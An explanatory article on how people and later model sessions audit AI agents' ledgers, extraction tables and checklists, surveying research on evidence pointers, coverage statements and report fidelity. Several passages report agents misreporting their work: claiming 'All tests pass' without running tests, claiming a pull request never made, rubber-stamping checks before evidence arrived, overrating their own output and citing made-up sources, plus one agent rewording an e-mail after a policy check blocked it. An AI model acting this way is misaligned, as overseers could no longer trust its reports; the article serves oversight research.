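# Auditing the Working Records of AI Models: Ledgers, Extraction Tables and Verification Checklists

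## What records does a model write while it works, and who checks them?

An AI model that works on a task for hours usually keeps *working records*, which are lasting files or tables it writes about the task while doing it. Examples include lists of what it has found and finished, tables of data, and notes on what it has checked. People read these records to judge and correct the work, and later runs of the model use them to continue it. Auditing a record means comparing it with evidence of what the model did and with the material it worked from.

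A language model is a program that generates text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each one based on the text before it. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. A model can only produce text, so to act it writes a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format to run a command, open a file or search the web. Ordinary software around the model, called the *harness*, runs the call and adds the result to the context. The harness also stores the model's files and starts its sessions. A session is one continuous run with one history, and a new session contains none of the old text unless the harness or a file supplies it. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

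### Why long tasks need files

Every tool result adds text, so a long task eventually outgrows the model's context window. Well before then, the model retrieves information from its context less accurately as the context gets longer. Anthropic calls this decline "context rot" and attributes it partly to the transformer architecture, which relates every token to every other token. A text of *n* tokens therefore has *n*² pairs.

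Engineers can free space in the context window by compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary and lets the same agent continue. They can also clear the window and start a fresh agent with a handoff file. In a post on harness design, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed these resets because it tended to wrap up work early as it neared its perceived context limit. Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, and the engineer dropped the resets. Newer models may therefore need fewer resets, but compaction also discards text. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that such decisions are irreversible unless the harness has stored the original messages, and that it is hard to know which tokens a later step will need.

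A file outside the context window avoids some of the loss. When Claude played Pokémon, it kept tallies over thousands of steps, and after each reset it read its notes and continued in-game training sequences that lasted hours. For scientific computing, Anthropic recommends a progress file that works like lab notes and records current status, completed tasks, known limitations and failed approaches. One sample entry names an equation solver that didn't work for the problem and the solver that replaced it. Without that entry, the model would probably try the first solver again in the next session.

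### Ledgers, extraction tables and checklists

Suppose a hospital research group asks an agent to review 40 clinical trial reports on a blood-pressure drug. The job takes several sessions, and at the end the agent leaves three working records.

- A **ledger** has one entry per fact, claim, decision or task, each with a status. One entry might read: "Trial 17 gives follow-up as 12 weeks in the abstract and 10 weeks in the methods section. Used 10. Status: open."
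- An **extraction table** holds values that the model took from source documents. Here it has 40 rows, one per trial, and 15 columns for things like the dose, the number of participants and the change in blood pressure. That makes 600 cells.
- A **verification checklist** lists the required checks and marks each as passed, failed or not done. One line might read: "Participant numbers compared with the results section in all 40 reports: passed."

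Real files often mix these kinds of record. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* gives a template for Codex, the company's coding agent. The file has a progress list with checkboxes and times, a section for discoveries with brief evidence, and a log of the reason, date and author of each decision. If the agent stops halfway through a step, it has to write down what it has done and what remains. Most of this is a ledger, though a tick against a test is closer to a checklist entry. OpenAI wants the file to be complete enough that an agent with no memory of the project, or a human novice, could restart the work from it alone.

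The trial review also produces other text, which is easy to confuse with the records.

| Text | Who composes it | What it holds in the trial review | What usually becomes of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working record | The model | Ledger entries, 600 values, checklist marks | It stays with the project, and the model can edit it |
| Execution log | The harness | Each file the agent opened and each command it ran, with the result | It stays on the operator's systems, if the operator keeps it |
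| Final report | The model | A message with the main finding and an account of the work | It goes to the user |
| Chain of thought | The model | Reasoning text, such as the case for 10 weeks over 12 | The system usually discards it |

These kinds of record overlap a little. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a log format that captures the chain of thought as well as prompts, replies and tool calls with their arguments and results. It is unclear how much the logged reasoning would help an auditor. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, warn that reasoning text may be an after-the-fact account that does not match the process inside the model. They would keep a maintained file of criteria, evidence and assumptions instead of the reasoning text.

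They argue that such files help when work needs revising. In their example, a system writes a memo on expanding telehealth, and someone then requires the policy to be budget-neutral in its first year. If the decision criteria are in a separate file, a person edits that file and the system rebuilds the ranking of options, the implementation plan and the memo, leaving the evidence on how patients use telehealth unchanged. If only the memo survives, someone has to work out the criteria from its prose. Similarly, if the hospital group had only a final report, it could read the drug's average effect but could not trace that average back to the cells used to calculate it.

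For an auditor, the distinction between record and log matters more than the others, because the model chooses which tool calls to make but does not write the log of them. If the model opened only 31 of the 40 reports, a complete log will contain 31 openings, regardless of what the ledger lists. The log can establish that the model opened report 17, and it may contain the full text that came back, but it does not establish that the model took the right number from that text.

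### Magentic-One, an early ledger design

Designers first gave agents ledgers partly to steer their work, before anyone treated the ledgers as evidence. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft Research system in which a lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs four others. One browses the web, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it.

When the Orchestrator receives a task, it fills in a *task ledger*. It lists facts that the request supplies or that the system has verified, facts to look up, facts to derive by calculation or reasoning, and educated guesses. A separate heading for guesses lets the model record uncertain information from its training without presenting it as established, and the other agents can use these guesses if they get stuck. The Orchestrator then adds a plan, a sequence of steps in ordinary language with an agent assigned to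 each. The agents treat the plan as a hint and need not follow it exactly.

A second file, the *progress ledger*, directs the individual steps. Before each one the Orchestrator answers five questions:

1. Is the request fully satisfied?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What instruction should that agent get?

A counter goes up by one whenever the work loops or stalls. Once the counter passes a small threshold (at most two in the experiments), the Orchestrator stops, considers what went wrong, updates the facts and guesses, and writes a new plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and start again from the revised ledger. At the end, the Orchestrator reviews the ledger and the full transcript, then gives an answer or its best guess.

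Fourney and colleagues tested the design by swapping in a simpler Orchestrator that only chose who should act next. Performance on the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general AI assistants, fell by 31%. The swap removed planning, loop detection and explicit instructions as well as the ledgers, so the ledgers' own share of the drop is unknown.

For an auditor, the design had two weaknesses. The ledger lasted for only one task, so on a benchmark with many similar tasks the agents had to keep rediscovering the same solutions. And the Orchestrator itself decided whether the work was complete. When the researchers had GPT-4o sort the problems in the system's logs, the second most common label was for tasks that the agents marked complete without properly validating the data.

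### Two kinds of auditor

In current designs, the files are kept for longer and are meant for more than one kind of reader. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a run of about 25 hours in which the agent wrote some 30,000 lines of code for a design tool. As it worked, the agent kept updating a file with the status of each milestone, the decisions so far and the known issues. The engineer in charge called this file "the shared memory and audit log". The agent used it to keep its place, and the engineer could leave for hours and then read it to find out what had happened.

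People are the first kind of auditor. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) sorts software developers' oversight work into setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing its output afterwards. Working records help most with reviewing the output, and with checking partway through a long run when nobody has watched the earlier hours. In the trial review, a person can see the final report, the three records and the 40 source documents, plus the execution log if the operator keeps one and grants access. But a person lacks the time to check everything, since the whole table would take 20 hours at two minutes per cell. Kainan and Hershman also note that code review developed around colleagues who could answer questions later, whereas once an agent's session ends, the reviewer has nobody to ask.

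The other auditor is a *later instance*, a new session of the same or another model that has the record but not the earlier session's context. It can see the 600 values, the statuses and the ticks, but not that the earlier session hesitated over trial 17, unless the ledger has an entry about it. Some harnesses provide more than the record. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, for example, a model can fetch selected parts of the stored event log, such as the events just before a particular action. A later instance could also reopen all 40 reports, much faster than a person could. But the record exists largely to spare it that work, so it will normally accept most entries and build on them.

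The two kinds of auditor can work in sequence. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled, model-driven process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and revises the memories. Users can let it make changes automatically or review each change before it takes effect. With the automatic setting, other sessions can rely on revised memories that no person has checked.

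### Accountability, auditability and auditing

People may be able to read a record but still be unable to hold anyone to account with it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of an agent that reads customer records, drafts an e-mail and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the e-mail disclosed information it should not have. The company needs to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

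Nian and colleagues separate three terms that people tend to confuse. *Accountability* is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. A system has *auditability* when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. *Auditing* is the process of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. A system can be auditable even if nobody audits it. Auditing a system that kept poor evidence is worse, because the audit may take weeks and still reach no verdict. Nian and colleagues conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

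They also distinguish auditability from observability, the engineer's term for being able to watch a system through traces and dashboards. A trace may show that the agent sent an e-mail but omit that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, and that the agent reworded it and tried again. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found a similar gap in 63 public artifacts on agents, including benchmarks and engineering notes. Monitoring or traces were clearly present in 37 of them, but knowing that an agent made a call does not establish who authorised it or whether anyone independently checked the result.

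In the hospital's case, accountability would mean being able to determine whether the agent followed the review protocol and who is responsible for a wrong number in the table. The records seem to be the right evidence for this if they are trustworthy, but that is difficult to establish.

### One source for the work and the record

The same system does the work and writes the record of it. Suppose report 31 gives 112 participants and the agent enters 121 in the extraction table. The ledger has "trial 31: extraction complete", and the checklist has "participant numbers compared with the results section: passed". An auditor will find that the three files agree, but this is weak evidence that the number is right, because all three depend on one model's reading of the same page. The agent may have made the comparison and repeated its mistake, or never made the comparison. The checklist entry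 would be the same in both cases, so the auditor needs the source document or the execution log to tell which happened.

The errors may lean towards overrating the work. Anthropic's post on harness design reports that agents "reliably skew positive when grading their own work", most visibly in matters of taste such as page design, though they also showed poor judgment on tasks with a verifiable outcome. This is an engineer's observation, not a controlled measurement, but researchers have since compared agents' reports with their logs to count the mismatches. The engineer gave the grading to a separate agent, which was much easier to make sceptical than the agent that had done the work. But early versions of the grader found real defects, decided they were minor and approved the work anyway. The engineer had to compare the grader's logs with their own judgment over several rounds before the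 grades were reasonable, and some bugs still got through.

Kainan and Hershman propose that the harness side sign its evidence cryptographically, so that anyone can detect later edits. They note that a valid signature establishes who produced a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is complete or true. If the hospital's harness signed the extraction table as soon as the agent saved it, the signature on trial 31 would verify even though the cell held 121.

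## What structure makes a record checkable?

An auditor could catch the wrong number for trial 31 in under a minute if the agent had copied the sentence from the report, with its page number, next to the cell. The auditor would compare 121 with one line of text, without having to trust the agent or reread the report. Computer scientists have long used a stricter version of this arrangement for ordinary programs.

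### Certifying algorithms

A conventional program takes an input *x* and returns an output *y*, and the user usually can't tell whether a bug has corrupted *y*. A *certifying algorithm* also returns a *witness* *w*, an easily checked proof that *y* is correct for *x*. A second program, the checker, reads *x*, *y* and *w* and accepts or rejects them.

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, explain the idea with graphs, which are sets of points, some of them joined by lines called edges. A graph is bipartite if every point can be coloured red or green so that each edge joins a red point to a green one. A conventional program only answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, a certifying program also returns the colouring, and the checker confirms that no edge joins two points of the same colour. If the answer is no, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of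 edges. Colours must alternate around a loop, so the starting point of an odd loop would need both colours. The user has to understand that argument, but not how the program found the loop or why every graph that isn't bipartite contains one.

Before relying on a checker, someone has to prove that it correctly tests whether the witness is valid, and that a valid witness guarantees a correct output. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) sets out both requirements formally. Proving them is usually much easier than proving the original program correct, because checkers are short. McConnell and colleagues add that the user should find it easy to see why the witness proves the answer. When a checker rejects, the output may be wrong or only the witness may be, and the user discards the output either way.

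The idea is a useful standard for working records because it does not depend on how the output was produced. An auditor may be able to check an entry even though nobody can prove that the large language model that wrote it is correct. In the trial review, the witness for the number of participants in trial 31 is a sentence and a page number, which are quick to check. The witness for the average fall in blood pressure is the 40 cells and a formula. A script can redo the calculation in a second, but this checks only the arithmetic, not whether the values in the cells are correct.

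Other entries are harder to check. A single reported stroke would refute the entry "None of the 40 trials reported a stroke", but no short passage can confirm it, so the agent can at best list the 40 places where it looked. For "Trial 9 was well conducted", the agent can cite passages on how the trial assigned patients to treatments, but two competent readers could agree on what those passages say and still disagree about whether the trial was well conducted.

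### Properties of a checkable entry

The line "Trials 1 to 10 extracted, participant numbers confirmed, no funding conflicts" contains three claims under one status, so an auditor who finds a mistake in one of them can't mark the line right or wrong. If each claim has its own entry, the auditor can mark only the mistaken one as failed.

Entries also refer to each other, as when an average depends on certain cells or a correction applies to an earlier entry. If the agent numbers entries by position, adding a line near the top renumbers everything below it, and "see item 12" then points to a different claim. Stable identifiers prevent this and let an auditor find conclusions that still depend on an entry the agent has withdrawn. Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, use stable identifiers in a question-answering agent whose software discards any update to a nonexistent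 entry.

An *evidence pointer* is a reference from an entry to the exact passage, file or tool call said to support it. Auditors can follow it to catch invented values and copying mistakes, such as 121 for 112. A page number with the sentence quoted lets an auditor check the entry quickly, while a pointer to "report 31" leaves them to search the whole document.

Keeping observations separate from inferences exposes faulty reasoning that would otherwise look like data. In Diehl and Lim's system, software copies every sentence the agent reads into an evidence store, and the model can cite these sentences but cannot create or alter them. The model's conclusions go in a separate list. When the agent finishes reading, a fresh call to the same model receives the question and the stored sentences but none of the conclusions. In one case, the agent had to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham.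 It had read who his mother was and who her sister was, but still proposed the wrong person. The fresh call, given the same sentences, answered correctly.

With two models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, the method scored 8.3 to 32.8 points higher than an agent that answered directly, measured by overlap with the correct answer. Some of the gain may come from extra reading, because the direct agent had to fit its answer into the same six turns as its reading and so could read one paragraph fewer.

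Records also need an explicit "unknown" status, because a blank can mean that a check failed, that it did not apply, or that nobody ran it. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a ledger in which every item starts as unknown and becomes true or false only when a check settles it. In one example, a company accepts a software vulnerability report if it has a description and either a severity rating with a curator-reviewed advisory or a link to a published advisory. If the curator's review is missing, an agent may accept the report anyway, or it may give up while the link, which could justify acceptance, is still unknown.

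PRIME fixes these rules before any checking starts, and its software rejects any conclusion that the recorded results don't justify. On 480 tasks, an agent that could read the requirements but had no such gate reported unjustified conclusions 26.7% of the time. With the gate it reported none, because the software blocks them by design. The software also used the "unknown" marks to identify which untried checks were worth running. It directed the agent to those checks and ran the rest itself, which raised the average score for justified conclusions from 30.1 to 59.2 out of 100, where 59.2 was the maximum possible on those tasks. Anyone who has the rules and the ledger can check a conclusion without rerunning the agent, so PRIME comes close to being a certifying algorithm.

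None of these properties exposes missing work. An agent that overlooks nine of 40 files can still produce 31 correct rows, and checking those rows won't reveal the missing nine. The record therefore also needs a *coverage statement*, an entry giving the total amount of required material and how much of it the agent examined. The total should come from somewhere other than the model's memory, such as a listing of the folder, because an agent that overlooked nine files may otherwise write "31 of 31".

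Finally, the agent should add corrections without erasing the old entry. If it overwrites 12 weeks with 10, an auditor can't see that the report contradicts itself, or find the later entries that used 12. (Whether anyone could secretly rewrite the old entry is a matter for tamper-evident storage.)

But a history of old values can mislead the next reader. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, tested this with QuantHarness, a system in which agents turn a written request into a trading strategy. When the code-writing model had to work out the current data choice from a raw history of accepted, superseded and rejected ones, it used an obsolete or rejected choice in 11 of 30 runs. It never did so when it received only the accepted choice. An old entry therefore needs a visible mark that it is out of date and a link to its replacement.

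### Rewriting a vague note

Suppose the agent in the trial review writes: "Went through the reports for follow-up times. Trial 17 was inconsistent, sorted it out." An auditor can do very little with this. It leaves out what the inconsistency was, how the agent resolved it and how many reports "the reports" covers. The part about trial 17 could become this entry:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | F-017-2 |
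| Claim | Trial 17 followed its participants for 10 weeks |
| Observed | Abstract, page 1: "followed for 12 weeks". Methods, page 4: "final visit at week 10" |
| Inferred | The methods section describes the visits actually planned, so the table uses 10 |
| Opened in | Tool call 212 |
| Status | Open: the two passages disagree and no other source settles it |
| Replaces | F-017-1 (12 weeks, from the abstract), kept and marked superseded |

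The rest of the note becomes a coverage statement with its own identifier: "Follow-up time extracted from 31 of 40 reports. Total taken from the folder listing, tool call 4. Reports 32 to 40 not opened. Status: incomplete."

The new version is several times longer, and most entries don't need this much text. When a report states a value only once and in plain words, the cell needs only a page number and a quotation. But an auditor can now check whether the agent was right about trial 17 by reading two short quotations, and can see that nine reports are missing without opening any files.

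### LEDGER: building the structure from the log

The entry above still depends on the agent to write it honestly and completely. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system for OpenAI's Codex that instead builds the links between claims and evidence from the execution log. The working agent writes none of this record. A second model, the tracer, runs alongside the agent and organises what it did.

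Codex calls outside software at set moments, such as the start of a session, before and after a tool call, and when the agent stops. Each time, LEDGER saves the event and refreshes its copy of the session transcript. These events can miss some tool activity, so LEDGER treats the transcript as the complete version. A parser then sorts the transcript's rows into *trace records*, such as messages, tool calls with their results, and errors. If rows are missing or unrecognised, the parser writes a coverage record instead of silently dropping them.

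The tracer groups closely related trace records into *evidence nodes*. For example, a command and its output form one node, and each file, table or plot forms another. It then groups evidence nodes into *workflow nodes*, which are phases of the work. There are six kinds: context, plan, inspect, execute, validate and claim. In the trial review, opening the 40 reports would be an "inspect" phase made up of many evidence nodes.

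Last, the tracer draws edges between nodes. There are six types.

| Edge | Relation | What it could link in the trial review |
|---|---|---|
| frames | A requirement or plan sets the context for later work | The review protocol and the choice of 15 columns |
| uses | A step takes a file or other resource as input | The averaging script and the extraction table |
| produces | A step creates or changes something | The averaging script and the results file |
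| informs | A result shapes a later step | The mismatch in trial 17 and a decision to reread methods sections |
| checked_by | A later step validates a result | The participant numbers and a second reading of them |
| supports | Evidence justifies a claim or choice | The results file and the main finding in the final report |

An auditor starts from the main finding, follows the "supports" edge back to the results file and the "produces" edge back to the script, then opens the underlying trace records to see the command and its output. The auditor can also look for a "checked_by" edge and find out what the check covered.

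Only the trace records are free of interpretation, because a parser with fixed rules always produces the same records from the same transcript. Above that level, the tracer model decides which records belong together, what phase they form and whether an output supports a claim, so a "supports" edge is one model's interpretation of another model's work. Kim and colleagues accept that these choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and they call the graph an aid to auditing, not a source of truth. Their interface includes the tracer's logs so a reviewer who finds a gap can tell whether the agent or the tracer made the mistake.

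In one of two sessions used to illustrate the system, the agent cleaned a dataset of hourly air-quality readings and described the daily pattern of each pollutant. Its first script failed because a software package was missing. The graph linked the failed run to the repair, the successful rerun and the checks on the output, and a reviewer could trace the reported pattern back to the plot, the tables and the script.

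In the other session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, that finds a shortest path through given points in order. After the first version passed its tests, the agent looked at how the library's existing functions treat missing points, added a safeguard and tested again. The agent reported one passing run in its final message, but the session's graph showed the tests of the original function separately from the later test of the safeguard, so a reviewer could see what each had covered.

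These examples show that the links can be built for real sessions and that they preserve details the final message leaves out, but not how often the links are right. Kim and colleagues did not count wrong edges or rebuild the same session several times to check whether the graph stayed the same, and they propose such repeat runs as future work. The graph did not expose a false final claim in either session. The examples also leave open whether reviewers find more errors with an interface like this.

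### EAIR: a fixed format for findings

The evidence on the value of a fixed format is better. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) studies companies where several agents share the work. In one scenario, each service agent grants a customer credit within its own limit, but the credits together exceed the company's cap. An Auditor Agent reads the log of a run and reports what went wrong.

The researchers gave the auditor 100 runs, of which 44 contained the failure they had designed the scenario to provoke. In one condition the auditor had to use a fixed report format, and in the other it had only a short prompt asking for free text. Software then tested whether each finding was *resolvable*, meaning that every piece of evidence named a real step in the log, referred consistently to the link between the agents involved, and quoted the log word for word.

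| Auditor's model | Report format | Target failures flagged | Resolvable findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Fixed | 44 of 44 | 80 of 81 (98.8%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Fixed | 44 of 44 | 83 of 85 (97.6%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | Fixed | 41 of 44 | 70 of 73 (95.9%) |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | Fixed | 18 of 44 | 21 of 28 (75.0%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Free text | 43 of 44 | 42 of 87 (48.3%) |

The free-text auditor was good at spotting problems. It reported a risk in all 44 runs, though the table shows 43 because software couldn't recognise the heading in one report. It quoted the log about 11 times per finding, but only 46 of its 87 findings tied the quotations to identifiable steps. To check the other 41, a person would have had to search the log for the quoted words. The fixed format made findings easier to trace, but there is no sign here that it made the auditor better at noticing the failures.

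Without the fixed format, the auditor also lost its special tools and a validator that tested reports before submission, so the gap of about 50 points reflects the loss of all three. Each combination also ran only once. It is therefore hard to say how much the format would achieve without the validator.

A report can follow the required structure even if the model never looked at the evidence. Grok followed the structure in 97 of its 100 reports, yet it found no problem in 72 runs and missed more than half of the target failures. The logs show that it issued commands to inspect the evidence, waited less than a second, and filed clean verdicts before any output arrived. An auditor who had only the reports would have seen correctly formatted documents, without the timing that showed the checks were incomplete.

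### QuantHarness: organised files

Format matters for a whole folder of files as well as for single entries. Mao and colleagues took 44 records of completed runs from QuantHarness and had GPT-5.5 audit each of them in three versions:

- *Organised*: the files had descriptive names, links between related files, and an index by role, such as "validation report" or "approved code".
- *Unorganised*: the files had the same contents, but only numbers for names, with no links or index.
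- *Final-only*: the auditor had just the finished strategy and the summary files.

For each record, the auditor had to find 12 or 13 pieces of evidence and return the correct location and hash for each one. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The auditor recovered 100% of the evidence from the organised files, 43.2% from the unorganised ones and 27.6% from the final-only version.

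The researchers then tried to replay the decisions. Software took the evidence that the auditor had found, reran the tests on the approved strategy, and worked out whether the system had been right to accept the version it received. In 28 of the 44 records, someone had altered the code after approval. The replay worked for all 44 organised records and for none of the others. A replay fails if any required file is missing, so a record with most of the evidence fails just like one with very little. The replay used the saved verdict of the model that had originally reviewed each strategy instead of running that model again.

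The 43.2% depends on the auditor's limit of twelve tool calls per record, so it doesn't measure how much evidence anyone could find in an unorganised folder. The auditor could look up several files by role in one call only in the organised version. With the unorganised files, even a perfect search would have used all twelve calls. An auditor with more calls could probably have found much more, since the contents were all there. More calls would not help with the final-only version, because the intermediate files were missing.

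### The four fields of Omni-Decision

Both experiments concern auditors who work after the task is done. In *Omni-Decision* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the agent itself relies on the structure as it works. The system answers questions that need evidence from video, audio and the web, and it keeps an evidence ledger with four fields. One question asked how many days separated the Fiji and Los Angeles scenes in a travel video.

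- **Open needs** are the things the agent still has to find out. At the start these included the date of each scene.
- **Fact slots** hold the values and calculations that the answer requires. The number of days started empty and ended as 81.
- **Confirmed evidence** holds observations with their sources. One entry is a title card dated October 26, with its place in the video, 2:18 to 2:31.
- **Unresolved conflicts** hold contradictions between observations, with both sources kept.

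The planner, a language model, reads the ledger and picks the next action. A critic then judges whether the result is sufficient for the open needs. Only the reducer, an ordinary program that follows fixed rules, can write to the ledger. The system is ready to answer when no essential need is open, every fact slot has a verified value, and no conflict remains. If repeated attempts to finish fail these checks, the system gives its best answer and marks it as forced.

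The system answered 81.39% of 360 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced the ledger with a running prose summary of about the same length, accuracy fell to 68.33%. Accuracy was 60.28% with only the raw history of tool results, but that version also lacked the check on whether the agent was ready to answer. The comparison with the summary is therefore fairer, and it suggests that a model keeps track of unfinished work better from a list of open items than from prose.

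An auditor can also use the share of needs left open in the ledger as a rough warning sign. On average, the agent closed 66.2% of its needs when its answer was correct and 32.8% when it was incorrect. But an open need doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, since about a third were still open when the answer was correct, partly because some needs are optional.

A closed need also doesn't prove that the answer is right. GPT-5.2 is both planner and critic, in separate calls, so both may miss the same things. The critic also reads only text, so if a perception tool misreads a sign in the video, the ledger will record the misreading with a precise time. Ma, Zhu and colleagues manually reviewed the 67 wrong answers and traced 27 to faulty perception and another 9 to missed conflicts or to needs that the critic had closed on too little evidence.

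### A citation can resolve without supporting the claim

All of these designs make it easier to trace a claim to its source. Software can test whether a cited source exists and whether the agent opened it, but neither test establishes that the source supports the claim.

Some cited sources don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models made up 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. It adds that measures of how well sources support claims usually assume the sources exist, and so overstate how reliable citations are.

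An agent can also cite a real page that it never read. Diehl and Lim's software prevents this by letting the model cite only sentences already in the evidence store. Diehl and Lim note that the check confirms that the agent read the cited sentences, "not that they support the claim". A wrong conclusion with valid citations can therefore stay on the list and send the agent to the wrong documents.

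Suppose an extraction table has a column for the number of participants analysed, and the entry for trial 8 is 160. The entry points to page 5 of the trial report, which the agent opened and quoted exactly as "160 patients were randomised", meaning that they were assigned to a treatment by chance. The entry is still wrong, because 12 patients dropped out and the analysis included only 148. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) gives a similar case from chemistry, in which an agent called ChemCrow planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

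Such failures are common, though the rates depend on what researchers count. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that only 30% to 46% of all claims in a response were supported by the citation directly after them. A model made these judgments, and people agreed with it on 93% of a sample. Some of the other claims were supported by another cited page or by a search result that the agent had not cited. The figures are much higher when researchers count only claims that come with a cited page. On one such test, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports accuracy ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

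Ma, Shukla and colleagues check separately whether a reference resolves and whether it supports the finding. Their result of 80 out of 81 covers only the first check, which is mechanical. They used another model, GPT-5 mini, to judge support, and it accepted all 37 findings it reviewed from runs without the target failure. This is encouraging, but it again depends on one model's reading of another's evidence.

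Khosravi and Huo reduce the need for such readings by restricting most checks to questions that software can settle, such as whether a report has a severity rating. They still warn that "authorization is not truth", because the rules may be wrong or a check may return the wrong result. Much of the trial review can't be checked this way. A script can confirm that page 5 of report 8 contains the number 160, but someone has to read the sentence to know what the number refers to. Few people have time to do that for all 600 cells, so an auditor would normally check a sample.

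## How closely do agents' reports match what they did?

An auditor can't tell from a sample of cells whether the agent opened all 40 trial reports. The execution log would show this, but few people read logs. Most read the agent's final report and use it to decide how much more to check.

Suppose the agent opened only 31 of the 40 trial reports. If it writes in its final report "I extracted doses, participant numbers and results from the trial folder", it leaves an *undisclosed gap*, unfinished work that it neither admits nor explicitly denies. If it writes "I read all 40 reports in full", it *overclaims*, because the statement contradicts its execution log. An agent that did open all 40 needn't mention that it opened report 17 twice. That omission is ordinary brevity, because the user loses nothing by not knowing.

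### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work its final report covers. They used 5,851 coding sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, that developers had recorded in their own projects. About 83% of the sessions ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A language model split each report into claims. Fixed rules then matched each claim to at most one logged action, and a model handled the claims the rules couldn't match.

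The *unreported share* is the fraction of logged actions that no claim refers to:

unreported share = 1 − (actions that at least one claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

The second measure, *recoverability*, is how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report alone. A model saw only the report and listed the actions it implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. To score the list, take the smaller of the listed and logged counts for each type, and add these up to get the overlap:

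recoverability = 2 × overlap ÷ (actions in the list + actions in the log)

A score of 1 means that the counts match exactly, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

Suppose the agent in the trial review makes 50 tool calls to open 40 reports, save the extraction table six times and run scripts four times. In its final report, the agent claims that it read all 40 reports, filled in the table and ran the averaging script. Each claim counts as one action, so the unreported share is 1 − 3/50, or 0.94. If the model that reads the final report lists one action of each type, the overlap is 3 and the recoverability is 6/53, or 0.11. If it lists 40 readings instead of one, the overlap is 42 and the recoverability rises to 84/92, or 0.91.

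In the real sessions the unreported share averaged 0.906, so reports referred to about one action in eleven. Recoverability averaged 0.202.

A high unreported share does not necessarily mean a report is bad, because a good summary leaves things out. The report in the example is true and tells the user what they need to know, yet its unreported share is 0.94. If the agent had opened only 31 reports and claimed to have opened all 40, the log would contain 41 actions and the unreported share would be 0.93, a slightly better score for a false report. The share also depends heavily on the lengths of the session and the report. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Four claims can refer to at most four actions, so a session with those figures scores at least 0.93 regardless of what the claims are.

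Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that reports have to be shorter than logs, but focus on how little of the process reports include. Someone who reads only the final report usually can't tell how the agent reached its result. Good and bad sessions differed little in this respect, as the unreported share of the process was only 1.6 percentage points higher when developers later changed or deleted the agent's code.

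### A false-claim rate that failed its check

An auditor would rather know how many of the claims were false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure this too, and their pipeline found no support in the log for 35.3% of claims. But a language model had made about half of these judgments, so they judged 99 of the claims it had assessed by hand, without seeing its verdicts.

The model and the human coder agreed on only 56% of the 99 claims. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the human coder accepted 36%. In 37 cases the model credited the agent with something the human coder couldn't find in the log, and the opposite happened in seven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusion from the 35.3%, though they think the true rate is probably higher because the model's errors favoured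 the agents. The hand-coded figure can't replace it because the 99 claims came only from those that the fixed rules couldn't settle.

Some reports clearly did not match what the agent had done. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any of them. Another said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project) when it had only inspected an earlier automated run and read some files.

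### Reports that follow the plan

Agents often write a plan before they start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked whether the final report describes what the agent planned or what it did when the two differ. They turned the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* into sequences of action types and compared them using the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with or without other steps in between. They defined two quantities:

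divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) ÷ length of *P*

repair = [LCS(*R*, *P*) − LCS(*R*, *L*)] ÷ length of *R*

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports doing all three. Two of the three planned steps are in the log, so divergence is 1/3. The report matches the plan on three steps and the log on two, so repair is also 1/3. A positive repair score means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

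The median repair score across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the score rose with divergence (correlation 0.55), and adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the relationship. When agents had departed furthest from their plans, their reports usually resembled the plan more than the log.

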